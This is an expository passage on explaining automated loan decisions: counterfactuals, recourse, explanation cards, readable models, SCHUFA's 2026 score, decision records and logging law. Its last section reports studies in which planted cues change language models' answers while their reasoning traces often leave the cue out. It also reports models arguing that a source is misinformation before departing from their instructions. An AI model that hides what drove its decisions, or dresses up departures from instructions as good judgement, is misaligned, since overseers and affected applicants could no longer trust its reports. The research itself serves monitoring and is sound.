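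Stating every possible change would overwhelm most applicants and could reveal the model. An applicant who knows they were 60 points short could work out the lender's formula from only three counterfactuals. If an extra 15,000 of income would make up the 60 points, each thousand is worth 4 points. The same reasoning gives 10 points for each thousand in the bank and −60 for a missed payment. Wachter and colleagues thought counterfactuals were less likely than other disclosures to reveal trade secrets, provided their number was reasonably limited. For a model this simple, the limit would have to be very low.

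The lender's letter should start with the missed payment, because the record of it may be wrong and the applicant is best placed to notice. It can then give one change in savings and one change in income that would each have changed the decision. The lender should set the rules for choosing these counterfactuals in advance, as with the reference case for attributions, so that it cannot pick whichever ones suit it.

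### Changing an input and acting in the world

People can rarely change one fact about their lives without changing others, even though a lender can change a single number in their file. Barocas and colleagues consider a model that counts both income and length of employment. An applicant who learns that a higher income would have been enough might find a better-paid job, which resets their length of employment to zero, and be refused again. If they had waited for a raise in their old job, both factors would have improved, and a smaller raise could have been enough. An explanation that mentions only income leaves out this risk.

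Wachter and colleagues knew that their method treated factors as independent, and defended this partly because people can use counterfactuals to check the data for errors. If the lender recorded a missed payment by mistake, correcting it does not change the applicant's income or savings. They also doubted that organisations could build an accurate model of how every factor affects the others and explain it to the public. This defence works well when a counterfactual is used to contest a decision, but much less well when it is used as advice about the future.

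Researchers call changing one's situation to get a better decision "algorithmic recourse". Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, argue that counterfactuals show people what situation they need to reach but not how to reach it. In their example, a lender approves anyone whose salary plus five times their bank balance is at least $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 reaches only $200,000. If the balance stays the same, the counterfactual salary is $100,000, a rise of 33%. But if people in this applicant's position save 30% of their salary, earning $10,000 more also adds $3,000 to the balance. A salary of $85,000, a rise of about 13%, is then enough (85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000).

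The 55,000 income given in the invented lender's letter can be too high or too low. If the applicant saves a fifth of any extra income, earning 50,000 would raise their balance to 6,000 within a year and get them exactly 500 points, so they would not need to earn 55,000. If they earn 55,000 by moving to an expensive city and their balance falls to 2,000, they will score only 480.

Karimi and colleagues therefore search for the action that takes the least effort instead of the nearest altered file, and calculate the action's effects on other factors before running the model. They tried this on German credit data with a 32-year-old man whom the model classified as a risky customer. The ordinary counterfactual was to be six years older. Their method suggested waiting one year and borrowing 800 less, which by their measure took 42% less effort. That measure divides each change by the factor's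 range and adds up the results, so, like other distance measures, it doesn't reflect how badly this man needed the full amount.

They also separate facts that nobody can change, such as race; facts that change only through something else, such as a credit score; and facts that people can act on directly, such as a bank balance. Advice to "raise your credit score" leaves the applicant to work out how.

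The main difficulty is that the method assumes complete knowledge of how the factors affect one another, and a lender does not have this. It does not know whether this applicant will save a fifth of a pay rise or spend it on rent. But the applicant may have a fairly good idea, and for a model with few factors the lender can leave the prediction to them by listing combinations that would be enough:

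| Income | Balance needed with one missed payment |
|---|---|
| 40 | 10 |
| 45 | 8 |
| 50 | 6 |
| 55 | 4 |

This list also shows that partial progress is not enough. Someone who saves 3,000 of the 6,000 scores 470 and is refused again. *Iterative Partial Fulfillment of Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) studies people who reapply after following only some of the advice, and suggests that banks may need to tell applicants what to expect if they do this.

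### If the threshold rises to 520

Suppose the lender raises its threshold from 500 to 520 the following spring. Each change listed in its letter would bring the applicant to exactly 500, so none of them would now be enough for approval.

If the applicant proves in April that they never missed the payment, the new threshold should make no difference. The lender wrote that it would have approved the loan in November without the missed payment, and that is still true. Correcting an error means deciding the original application again with the right facts, and an applicant should not lose a loan because the correction took five months.

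The harder case is an applicant who really did miss the payment and has since saved 6,000. Wachter and colleagues suggest two ways to protect such people. The lender could keep using the old model for anyone it had already advised, or it could promise by contract to approve them if they made the stated change within a set period.

The lender may have good reason to object. A default costs it nine times what a repaid loan earns. If a recession reduces repayment at a score of 500 from 90% to 85%, the lender would lose, on average, half of what a repaid loan earns on each loan it made to keep its promise (0.85 − 9 × 0.15 = −0.5).

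Applicants can also follow the advice without becoming better borrowers. Someone who borrows 6,000 from a relative for a week has a balance of 10,000 but is no more likely to repay. If many people do this and the lender retrains its model, a high balance may count for less, which also harms those who really saved. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) studies how advice can undermine itself in this way. In the paper's example, a company screens software engineers partly by their activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Rejected applicants who learn this can use tools that generate activity automatically, and later versions of the model may ignore GitHub activity as a result. Advising applicants to get a master's degree is safer, because studying for one makes them better engineers.

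König and colleagues tested three ways of producing advice. Advice from ordinary counterfactuals and from Karimi and colleagues' method often stopped working once the model was retrained, because both can recommend changing signs of being qualified without making the person qualified. Advice that aimed to make the person qualified kept working across a wide range of simulated settings. For a lender, this favours advice such as paying off another debt over advice to show a particular balance on a particular day.

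The lender could also build a margin into its advice. If it had recommended a balance of 12,000, the applicant would have scored 520 and got the loan despite the new threshold. But everyone who followed this advice would have to save an extra 2,000, even if the threshold never moved. Advice is even more likely to stop working when places are limited, because each applicant who improves makes it harder for the rest to succeed. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse*, a 2025 paper, trains a system to give recommendations designed to stay valid for a stated period, even as other applicants act on theirs.

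On balance, a lender that recommends a costly change should be bound to approve an applicant who makes it within a limited time, such as six months, provided that the applicant's other circumstances have not worsened. The lender knows far more than the applicant about when its threshold might change, and it can choose a period short enough to keep its losses small. If it won't promise this, it should say plainly next to the advice that the requirements may change.

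### Explanation cards

Even if the model stays the same, people may conclude more from a counterfactual than it supports. Günther and colleagues imagine a 32-year-old applicant with an income of $50,000 and a balance of $4,000, who learns that a balance of $14,000 would get her a loan. She plans to raise her income to $55,000, save $5,000 a year and apply again at 34. Her plan relies on assumptions that the bank never confirmed, and the 2026 paper on explanation cards gives them names:

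- Monotonicity: exceeding the recommended value does no harm. If $14,000 is enough, so is $16,000.
- Stability of the counterfactual: the advice still works if her other facts change somewhat, for example because she is two years older.
- Stability around the input: the same change would work for similar applicants, such as a friend of about her age with a slightly lower income.

Here f(x) is the score of a file x, t is the threshold, x₀ is the applicant's file and x_C is the counterfactual. The counterfactual is monotone in a factor if the score stays at or above t however far that factor rises above its value in x_C. It is stable if every factor has a range, with its value in x_C strictly inside, such that f(x) ≥ t for every file within those ranges. It is stable around the input if every factor has a range around its value in x₀ such that every file within those ranges scores below t,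 but scores at least t after the same change, x_C − x₀.

The invented lender's formula is monotone in income and balance, since more of either always adds points. But none of the counterfactuals in its letter is stable. Each leads to exactly 500 points, the threshold for approval, so an applicant who saved the 6,000 but whose income fell by 1,000 would score 496 and be refused. This happens because the counterfactuals were found by searching for the nearest approved case, which usually lies at the threshold.

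More complicated models can reject people who do more than the counterfactual recommends. Günther and colleagues trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict whether people had high incomes. One person's counterfactual was to work more hours, but working even more than the recommended number lost them the favourable prediction. The person receiving the explanation cannot tell whether the model behaves like this. Without either form of stability, even a monotone explanation is uninformative in the sense Günther and colleagues defined a year earlier.

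An explanation card adds the missing information to the counterfactual. The sample loan card is for an applicant in a German credit dataset, refused by a decision tree, and it contains:

- the refusal and the advice, which is to open a savings account and put 100 Deutschmarks in it
- the conditions under which the advice holds, namely that savings stay above 100 marks and the applicant does not open a checking account
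- the facts that make no difference, which are housing and other credits
- a warning that changes in other facts, such as the applicant's job or number of dependants, may alter the decision
- a description of similar applicants who would get the same advice, namely people younger than 26.5 with no checking account and savings below 100 marks

The condition about the checking account shows why a card is useful. A person who had just decided to save might well open one, and the bare counterfactual includes no warning against it. A second sample card, for income predictions, recommends a master's degree and a 32-hour week, but warns that the advice fails if the person's education goes beyond a master's. Both conditions are odd enough that a lender might want to re-examine its model before sending such a card.

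For a single decision tree, these conditions are easy to find. Each question on the path to approval, such as "Are savings above 100 marks?", sets a limit on one factor, and together the limits define the region in which the advice holds. A model with hundreds of trees has no single path, so the lender would have to search for such a region or test many files. If the region is tiny, the applicant can see from the card that the advice is almost useless before spending two years saving.

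A card for the invented lender might read:

> If you apply again with at least 12,000 in your account, your score will be high enough, as long as your income is still at least 35,000 and you haven't missed any more payments. Your age, job and address make no difference. Other applicants who scored between 420 and 499 could also reach our threshold by adding 8,000 to their savings. We will apply the same formula and threshold to your application if we receive it by 31 May.

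The last sentence goes beyond the sample cards, which describe the current model and include no commitment about later versions. The conditions also do not show whether the applicant can change one factor without affecting another. The card can state that the applicant's income must stay above 35,000, but not whether saving 8,000 would require them to take a worse job.

Günther and colleagues stress that cards shift responsibility from the recipients of explanations to their providers. An applicant who draws a false conclusion without a card seems to have misread the explanation, whereas a card requires the organisation to work out in advance which conclusions are valid and state them. This also makes the organisation easier to hold to account, because a false statement about where the advice holds is a specific error that a regulator can test for.

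The supplier of a system and the organisation that deploys it may have to share this work. Under the AI Act, the supplier of a high-risk system will have to give deployers the information needed to interpret its output, and Günther and colleagues suggest that deployers could base their own explanations on a supplier's card. A lender that bought its scores would have to add its own threshold and state how long that threshold will apply.

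### Five kinds of counterfactual

A fact that would have changed one person's outcome may not change another's. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, listed nine properties that people might want from counterfactuals and proved which can hold together. They found five kinds of counterfactual explanation. Two give necessary reasons, facts in the file without which the outcome would have been different. The other three give sufficient reasons, facts that would have changed the outcome if they had been true.

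The lender's formula can illustrate all five if it treats missed payments as a yes-or-no input, deducting 60 points for yes and nothing for no, and if incomes and balances are never negative.

| Kind | What it can answer | For the refused applicant | Always exists? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global necessary | What do all refused applicants have in common? | Nothing, since people are refused for different reasons | No |
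| Sceptical necessary | Which facts about me would have reversed the decision if they had been anything else? | The missed payment | No |
| Global sufficient | What guarantees approval for anyone? | An income of 40 with a balance of 10 | Yes |
| Sceptical sufficient | What guarantees approval for anyone, counting only facts that are not yet true of me? | An income of 65 | No |
| Credulous sufficient | What would have been enough in my case? | An income of 55 | Yes |

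An income of 65 guarantees approval because even an applicant with an empty account and a missed payment would score 300 + 260 + 0 − 60 = 500. An income of 55 is enough for this applicant only because they have 4,000 in the bank. With an empty account, they would score 460. The pair in the third row guarantees approval for anyone, but it includes an income the applicant already has, so it is not a sceptical sufficient reason.

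Amgoud and Cooper show that nearly all existing tools, including those that search for the nearest case, produce only credulous sufficient reasons. Such reasons suit an applicant planning their next application, but they are the easiest kind to mistake for a general rule.

A sceptical necessary reason is more useful for contesting a decision because it identifies a fact that, if wrong in any way, would reverse the outcome. Amgoud and Cooper also consider necessary reasons closer to what people want because they are shorter. For example, "the missed payment" replaces a list of alternatives. Their argument is based on psychological research on other explanations, not on a test of these five kinds with applicants. A short reason is also little help to someone who cannot change the fact it identifies.

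Such reasons also depend on how the lender records its data. The original formula counts missed payments, and if the count changes from one to two, the applicant has 380 points and is still refused. The missed payment is then no longer a sceptical necessary reason, and the lender can give only a credulous one, that this applicant would have got the loan with no missed payments.

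## Setting out the path from data to decision

A refused applicant who asks how the lender reached its decision may want to know how the model calculated the score of 440. They may also want to know about the rest of the process, including who reported the missed payment, which version of the model the lender was using that day, who set the threshold at 500, and whether anyone looked at the result. If an employee attaches a neighbour's credit report to the file, the model will calculate the score correctly but from the wrong facts.

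### Models that people can read

The simplest way to explain a calculation is to use one that people can follow. The lender's formula is a point score, in which each fact adds or subtracts points. A rule list is a series of conditions that the software tries in order until one applies:

1. If the applicant has missed two or more payments, refuse.
2. Otherwise, if their income is at least 50,000, approve.
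3. Otherwise, if their account balance is at least 10,000, approve.
4. Otherwise, refuse.

Under these rules, the applicant with 440 points would reach the last line and be refused. A small decision tree also checks conditions in turn, but each answer determines the next question, so two applicants may face different questions.

With any of these models, the explanation is the calculation itself, so the lender needs neither LIME nor SHAP. This advantage disappears as the model grows, because a tree with thousands of branches is as hard to follow as a neural network.

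In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that organisations making high-stakes decisions should stop explaining black boxes, meaning models that are secret or too complex for anyone to understand, and use models people can understand instead. Her main objection was that an after-the-fact explanation must be wrong in some cases. If it always matched the black box, the organisation could use the explanation as its model instead. An explanation that agrees with the model for 90% of applicants is wrong for the other 10%, and applicants cannot tell which group they are in.

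Rudin also doubted that black boxes are much more accurate. Her best-known example was COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. She and her colleagues had found a short rule list that did about as well as COMPAS on data from Florida. The list predicted a new arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three earlier offences. A reader can see that the list treats young men differently from young women, and can object to it.

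She argued more generally that, for many datasets, a large number of different models predict almost equally well, and at least one of them is probably simple. Building an accurate black box therefore does not show that a readable model would be less accurate.

Complicated models also leave more room for clerical mistakes. COMPAS uses a questionnaire with more than 130 questions. If 1% of the answers are wrong, nearly three in four questionnaires will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 0.73), and the defendant cannot tell whether the mistake affected the score.

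Rudin proposed that nobody should use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable model performs equally well. A milder version would require companies that introduce a black box to report how accurate the readable alternatives are. Regulators could use this version more easily, since a lender with no such figure has probably never tried a readable model.

### What readable models cost in accuracy

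Seven years later, the evidence on accuracy is still mixed, and *Improving Explanations* (2026) says it is contentious whether a trade-off exists. The type of data accounts for part of the disagreement. According to *Transparent AI* (2025), simple models can be about as accurate as complex ones where the underlying relationships are simple or well understood, but may fall further behind on subtle patterns in data with very many dimensions. A loan file is a table of meaningful facts, so it should be one of the easier cases for readable models.

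Even on tabular data, readable models are often a little less accurate than opaque ones. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) reviews a comparison on 16 classification tasks from biology and drug research, in which opaque combinations of many models were more accurate than decision trees and rule lists, but by a limited margin. *XNNTab* (2025) introduced an interpretable neural network that beat conventional readable models on nearly all the datasets in the paper and usually came close to the black boxes. Newer designs may therefore recover much of the accuracy that conventional readable models lose.

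Developers also have to find the right readable model. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested sixteen readable methods on 216 real datasets. The best at predicting quantities were usually explainable boosting machines, which mostly add up a separate curve for each factor, and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula. The ranking was less predictable for classification tasks, such as predicting whether a borrower will repay, so a lender would have to try several methods. Methods that look for the simplest possible structure also took much longer to train.

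A small loss of accuracy can be expensive. Suppose the lender makes 1,000 loans, of which 950 are repaid and 50 default. If each repaid loan earns 1 and each default loses 9, the lender's profit is 950 − 450 = 500. If a readable model replaces five of the borrowers who would have repaid with five who default, the profit falls to 945 − 495 = 450. The default rate rises by only half a percentage point, but the lender loses a tenth of its profit and five people who would have repaid don't get a loan.

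That is a reason to measure the loss before choosing a model rather than assume it is large. It is also worth checking whether people understand the readable model better. The same 2025 review describes a study of real policy problems that found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability, but also found that readable models were not inherently more explainable.

### SCHUFA's twelve criteria

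In March 2026 SCHUFA, the German credit agency in OQ's case, did something close to what Rudin had recommended. It holds data on about 68 million people. As Huertas explains in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*, its old method used about 250 data points and the new one uses twelve criteria. SCHUFA gives each criterion a number of points, and anyone can add them up to get a score between 100 and 999. Seven of the criteria are:

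| Criterion | Fewest points | Most points |
|---|---|---|
| Payment disruptions | 100 | 264 |
| Enquiries and contracts for current accounts and credit cards, past 12 months | 0 | 117 |
| Enquiries from outside banking, past 12 months | 0 | 99 |
| Time at current address | 0 | 94 |
| Age of oldest credit card | 0 | 81 |
| Age of oldest bank contract | 0 | 69 |
| Mortgage or mortgage guarantee | 0 | 55 |

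The other five criteria are worth up to 220 points between them.

One example of a payment disruption is an undisputed debt that remains unpaid after at least two written reminders. SCHUFA gives 264 points to people who have no disruptions on file. Someone who has just settled one gets 100 points, which rises to 135 after a year and 152 after two. SCHUFA deletes the entry three years after the debt is settled. While a debt is outstanding, SCHUFA calculates no score and tells companies about the debt if they ask.

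The published points let readers compare SCHUFA's criteria. Someone who has lived at the same address for at least twenty years gets 94 points for it and loses them all by moving. If they have not recently applied for any accounts or cards, they get another 117 points. These fall to zero after three applications in twelve months, though SCHUFA counts several within 28 days as one. This person could therefore lose 211 points by moving house and applying for three cards, while someone who has just settled an overdue debt has only 164 points fewer than someone who never had one.

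SCHUFA says tests by its business customers confirmed that the new score still predicts accurately. This supports Rudin's argument, but SCHUFA still uses other models. heise online's *NextGen Scoring* reported that it had planned to replace well over fifty scores with one. In September 2026, however, the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* found that it still had others, including one for mortgages, according to Hesse's *Neuer Schufa-Score* (2026). Rhein-Zeitung's *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz* (2026) reported that companies can also get more credit data on request, although SCHUFA rejects the charge that this makes it less transparent than it claims. Some lenders apparently want more detail than twelve criteria provide, at least for certain loans.

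### Why people who could see their points still complained

Germany's consumer advice centres soon received complaints about the new score. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), by their national federation, vzbv, analyses cases from March to May 2026. The analysis is qualitative and uses particularly striking cases, so it does not show how common the problems are.

Several people's scores had worsened although their finances and payment behaviour had not changed. One man had more than €300,000 available and no debts, but scored only 695. Another had moved up a class under the old system and then dropped sharply a day later under the new one. When people asked SCHUFA for reasons, they sometimes received only general information about the method, or no answer.

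The published points explain why a person has a certain score now, but these people wanted to know why their score had fallen. Their data may not have changed, in which case the new method was the entire cause. SCHUFA cut the weight of enquiries, for example, from 40% in its bank score to about 20%, so other criteria had to count for more. To explain why a particular person's score fell, it would have to apply both methods to the same data and report which criteria made the difference. But it had treated the old weights as a trade secret, so people could see only the new method's points.

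According to Huertas, SCHUFA expected 8% of consumers to drop to a lower class, most often from "excellent" to "good". If that share applies to everyone in its files, more than five million people could reasonably ask this question.

Other complaints were about the criteria themselves. People objected to losing points for switching to a cheaper bank account, or for never having needed a credit card. One asked, "What does my flat have to do with my finances?" SCHUFA answers that people who have moved recently are statistically more likely to get into payment difficulties. It also says that people with mortgages default less often, so it awards 55 points for a mortgage and none of these to someone who bought a house without borrowing.

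Selbst and Barocas would call these rules nonintuitive, since people can follow them but not see their point. To judge the address rule, a forum would need to know how much more often people who have recently moved fail to pay, and whether the difference remains among people who match on the other eleven criteria. It would also have to decide whether a correlation is a good enough reason to penalise people for moving. German law now excludes address data from scores like these, which raises the legal question of whether the time spent at an address counts as address data.

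A 22-year-old complained of losing points merely for being young. SCHUFA gives the full 81 points only to people who have held a credit card for fifteen years, which is impossible at that age. Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Ist der neue Schufa-Score ungerecht gegenüber Jüngeren?* reported that a consumer advice centre thought young people's complaints were only partly justified, and that regional banks consider additional factors.

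Since 20 November, SCHUFA has had to disclose what influences its score most (Schaaf, 2026, *Schufa*). This disclosure is unlikely to settle complaints from people who could already see their points. German courts are still considering how much SCHUFA must explain.

The bank that turned a customer down may not have used the score the customer can see. SCHUFA reported that only about a quarter of the companies that had used its older industry-specific scores were using the new one, and that others had until the end of 2028 to switch. A customer could therefore add up all twelve criteria correctly and still learn nothing about the score the bank used. To find out which score that was and how the bank used it, the customer needs a record of the decision.

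### What a decision record must contain

A decision record has to contain enough information for someone who was not there to work out what happened. For the refused applicant, it could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Income | 40,000, from the application form of 12 November |
| Account balance | 4,000, from the bank statement the applicant sent |
| Missed payments | One, in March 2025, from a credit agency report obtained on 28 October for a quote |
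| Model | Version 3, approved by the head of credit risk in June |
| Score | 440 |
| Threshold | 500, set by the credit committee, in use since July |
| Rules applied after scoring | Identity check and maximum loan size, both passed |
| Result | Refusal, 12 November, 10:14 |
| Human action | None |
| Letter | Sent on 12 November, with a copy on file |

An investigator can reconstruct the refusal by putting the three stored values into version 3 of the formula. The result is 440, which matches the score in the record and is below the threshold in use that day. The later rules did not affect the result, and no employee intervened. The investigator can then check that the letter to the applicant matches this account.

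If the lender had stored only the three values, it might later run them through the wrong model. Suppose it retrains the model in December, and version 4 deducts 50 points for a missed payment. The same file would then score 450, and the lender would be explaining a score the applicant never received. The threshold needs a date for the same reason. Without one, nobody could tell how close the applicant came to approval in November once the lender raises the threshold to 520.

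Rules that apply after scoring can override the model. Another applicant might score 510 and still be refused because the loan would exceed a third of their income. Accurate attributions for that score would not give the reason for the refusal.

The entry "None" under human action also matters legally, because the GDPR's rules on automated decisions depend on whether a person took part. If an employee did, the record should include more than their name and a ticked box: which documents they opened, whether they had the power to approve the loan, what they decided and why, and how long they took. An employee who confirms a refusal four seconds after opening the file has probably not reviewed it. If a language model helped with the decision, the lender can also store its reasoning trace, although such traces have their own problems.

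### Turning records into explanations

Writing every explanation by hand from such records would take a lender a long time. *The dual function of explanations*, by Tsakalakis, Stalla-Bourdillon and colleagues, describes PLEAD, a British research project that generates explanations from records automatically. The project relies on provenance, a record of where something came from and which people, organisations and processes helped produce it.

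The project stores provenance as a network in which links connect data, activities and those responsible for them. The refusal would link to the score and the threshold, the score to version 3 of the model and the three facts, and the missed payment to the report from the credit agency. For this to work, according to Tsakalakis and colleagues, the record must make it possible to:

- tell different types of item apart, such as an application, an automated decision and a decision after human review
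- trace an outcome back to whatever influenced it
- assign responsibility for each action or output to a person or a piece of software
- identify each activity, when it happened and what it contributed to the outcome

The software generates an explanation in two steps. It first searches the network for a certain pattern, for example a fact that a calculation used, together with the source of that fact. It then inserts what it found into a template, and a language program turns the result into proper sentences. With the template "We subtracted [points] for [fact], which [source] reported to us on [date]", the lender's record would produce:

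> We subtracted 60 points for one missed payment in March 2025, which the credit agency reported to us on 28 October.

A different template could use the same record to give an auditor the model version and the name of whoever approved it. The program that writes the explanations is separate from the one that makes the decisions, so the lender does not have to simplify its model. The explanations can also cover events before the model ran, such as whether the applicant saw the notice about automated decisions.

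Tsakalakis and colleagues want organisations to use these explanations themselves, without waiting for someone to complain. A lender could generate them before sending refusals and hold back any refusal that relies on a credit report more than a week old.

The method describes the process around a model, not its internal workings. The 60 points in the example come from the lender's readable formula. With a black box, the lender would have to add an attribution to the record, and any error in that attribution would carry over into the sentence. Tsakalakis and colleagues acknowledge that computer-generated explanations have been better at describing how an organisation reached a decision than why. A template also produces an equally fluent sentence when an entry is false, and it cannot include anything that nobody recorded.

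### What organisations must log, and for how long

The EU's AI Act will require some of these records. Suppliers must design high-risk systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it works in use. Suppliers and deployers must each keep the logs they control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other laws provide otherwise. Financial institutions must keep them as part of the documentation that financial regulation already requires. Legislators have postponed these duties, which will apply to credit scoring and recruitment from 2 December 2027.

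The Act is much less specific about what a log entry must contain. It sets a minimum only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include when someone used the system, which database it searched, which input led to a match and who verified the result. The Act has no such list for credit scoring. A lender could perhaps comply by logging every software fault and new model version, without storing the threshold it applied to a particular person.

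Six months is also too short for many disputes. An applicant refused in November might not discover the false entry until the following summer. In the United States, Regulation B requires creditors to keep a consumer's application and the information they used to evaluate it for 25 months after notifying the applicant of the decision. Even that would have been too short for CK's dispute in Austria, which lasted more than five years.

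The GDPR, however, does not allow organisations to keep personal data for longer than they need it. The sensible solution is to keep the decision record for as long as the person can still bring a claim, restrict access to it in the meantime, and then delete it. The model versions and the history of thresholds need not contain any applicant's details, so the lender can keep them for longer.

### When two companies hold the evidence

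The record may be split between companies. If the invented lender bought its scores, the supplier would have the formula, its test results and the data behind each score. The lender would have the application form, the threshold, the later rules and any staff notes. Tsakalakis and colleagues consider a similar case involving a bank and a credit agency. Each must provide its own explanation, and they point out that combining the two may not be straightforward.

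The AI Act addresses part of this problem. Besides helping deployers to interpret the output, the supplier's instructions for a high-risk system must explain, where relevant, how to collect and store its logs. Contracts have to cover the rest. Huertas advises firms that use credit agencies to secure:

- enough information to explain the scoring logic to customers
- prompt notice of material changes to the method
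- timely help with checking data and handling disputes
- a right to audit the agency's compliance

A lender that signs a contract without these terms will find it hard to add them after an applicant complains. The most useful addition would be a shared reference number for each score, which both companies store with the date and model version. Without one, the supplier might look up the person's current score instead of the one it sent to the lender.

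Applicants also need to know whom to ask for an explanation. In *Verbrauchergerechtes Bonitäts-Scoring*, the federation vzbv demands that a company refusing a contract state which score it used, who calculated it and what part it played in the decision. The credit agency would then explain how strongly each factor affected the score, and in which direction.

Even when the lender and the credit agency both keep good records, neither may be able to find a mistake alone. Suppose that the bank where the applicant supposedly missed a payment admits its error, and the agency deletes the entry on 5 November. The lender's record contains a genuine report from 28 October, which its software read correctly. Anyone who asks the agency in December will learn that its file shows no missed payment. Only someone who compares the dates in both records will notice that the lender used an outdated report on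 12 November. With an up-to-date report, the applicant would have scored 500.

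## Explaining decisions made by language models

The lender's formula can use only a few fixed factors, so it ignores an applicant's covering letter or an employer's reference. A language model, which learns from huge amounts of text to continue any text it receives, can read such documents. A lender can give it the whole file and the lending policy and ask for a decision with reasons, and the reply may read like a careful loan officer's.

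A language model readily writes reasons for its decisions, which are hard to get from other complex models, but those reasons may not be what produced the decision. Suppose it refuses an applicant and cites a missed payment. The applicant could receive the same explanation whether the missed payment decided the case or poor spelling in the application letter did, and the missed payment was just a plausible reason to write.

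A language model produces text one small piece at a time, computing each piece from all the text before it. If it writes its decision before its reasons, the written reasons cannot have contributed to the decision. Many models now write a reasoning trace before they answer, so the trace can affect the decision. But the model also computes its answer from the applicant's letter, so the spelling can affect the decision without being mentioned in the trace.

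### Planting a cue

To find out whether traces leave out real influences, researchers plant one themselves. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, did this with multiple-choice questions. A lender could run the same test on loan files:

1. Give the model each file and record its decision.
2. Give it the same file with an added sentence that should make no difference, such as "A colleague thinks we should refuse this one."
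3. Pick out the files where the decision changed to the one the cue suggested.
4. Count how many of the traces for those files mention the cue.

Suppose the lender tests 1,000 files, the cue changes 200 decisions, and 50 of those 200 traces mention it. The disclosure rate is 50 ÷ 200 = 25%. The rate excludes the other 800 files because the cue had no visible influence on those decisions. The lender should also report the 150 undisclosed changes as a share of all 1,000 files (15%), because failing to mention cues does less damage when they rarely change the model's decisions.

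Chance can distort a test of whether a language model's explanations mention the cue that changed its decisions. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model can give different answers, and different explanations, when it runs twice on identical input. If 200 of 1,000 decisions change to a refusal after a cue is added to the files, but 30 would have changed anyway, then some of the 200 changes had nothing to do with the cue, and it was correctly left out of their reasoning traces. Running the unchanged files twice would show how often decisions change by chance.

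The measured rate also depends on what counts as mentioning the cue. Young applied two automated methods to the same 10,276 changed answers and classified 69.7% of the traces as mentioning the cue with one method and 82.6% with the other.

### What the test has found

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an early experiment from 2023, in which Miles Turpin and co-authors arranged the sample questions in a prompt (the text given to a model) so that the correct option was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that position for the next question too. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the models produced detailed arguments for their wrong answers without mentioning the pattern.

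Those models were not specifically trained to reason step by step, as many later ones were. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic tested two models that were, using six kinds of cue. When a cue changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning trace mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%. Traces that omitted the cue were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so a lender should not assume that a longer trace is more likely to disclose what influenced the answer.

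Young's results from March 2026 are better. They cover twelve open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Disclosure ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size predicted little. The kind of cue mattered a great deal:

| Cue pointing to a wrong answer | Traces that disclosed it |
|---|---|
| The model supposedly chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
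| A Stanford professor believes it | 53.9% |
| Data tags attached to the question list it as correct | 69.9% |
| The automated grading system expects it | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained it through unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% |

A lender should worry most about the top two rows, because loan files are full of earlier decisions and other people's opinions.

In Young's test, DeepSeek-R1 disclosed the cue in 74.8% of cases, almost twice the 2025 figure. Young suggests that more explicitly worded cues, changes to the model and a broader definition of disclosure could all have contributed to the difference. A published rate is so dependent on these conditions that it is a poor guide to how a model will behave on a lender's own files.

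Applicants are also unlikely to see the trace. Young searched for keywords related to the cue and found them in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young concludes that models suppress what they have recognised. That conclusion may be too strong, since a model that has to pick an option has little reason to discuss the question again in its answer. But a lender that sends out only the final answer would lose most of the disclosures, so it should store the trace in the decision record.

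Disclosure also depends on where the cue appears and whether it states the preference directly. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested fifteen open-weight models, including some of the largest available. Their cues revealed a user's preferences, for example that the user was politically conservative. They counted a reasoning trace as disclosing the cue's influence only if it recorded a decision to tailor the answer to the preference. All fifteen models disclosed the influence less often when the cue was in a document fetched by a software tool than when it was in the user's message. They also disclosed it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw emails or browsing history than when a summary stated it.

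A loan file combines both problems because it consists largely of fetched documents from which the model has to infer things. Telling the model to name its sources does not reliably help. When Gema and colleagues tried this, the gap in undisclosed influence between cues in the user's message and cues in fetched documents narrowed for seven models and widened for four. In four of the seven models where the gap narrowed, it did so mostly because undisclosed influence rose for cues in the user's message.

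A trace can even make a departure from instructions look responsible. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested whether models stay faithful to the source documents they have to work from. On what the paper calls opposing sources, 65.1% of a Claude model's traces contained an argument that the source was misinformation before the output departed from it. A reader who had not seen the original instruction could easily take the departure for good judgement.

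### Does an omission make a trace false?

Barez and colleagues call a reasoning trace faithful if it identifies every important cause of the answer and correctly describes how those causes led to it. The trace doesn't have to account for every calculation inside the model, but the answer must depend on the steps it gives. They also want the reasoning to be sound. If a model wrote that the longest side of a triangle was 16, when it was 13, and then used 13 to reach the right answer, the written reasoning would be unsound because someone following it would get a different result.

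They also used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers involving reasoning traces. In 21.7% of them, the method or safety argument depended on the traces being faithful. This was true of 14 of the 35 medical papers and 3 of the 13 law and finance papers.

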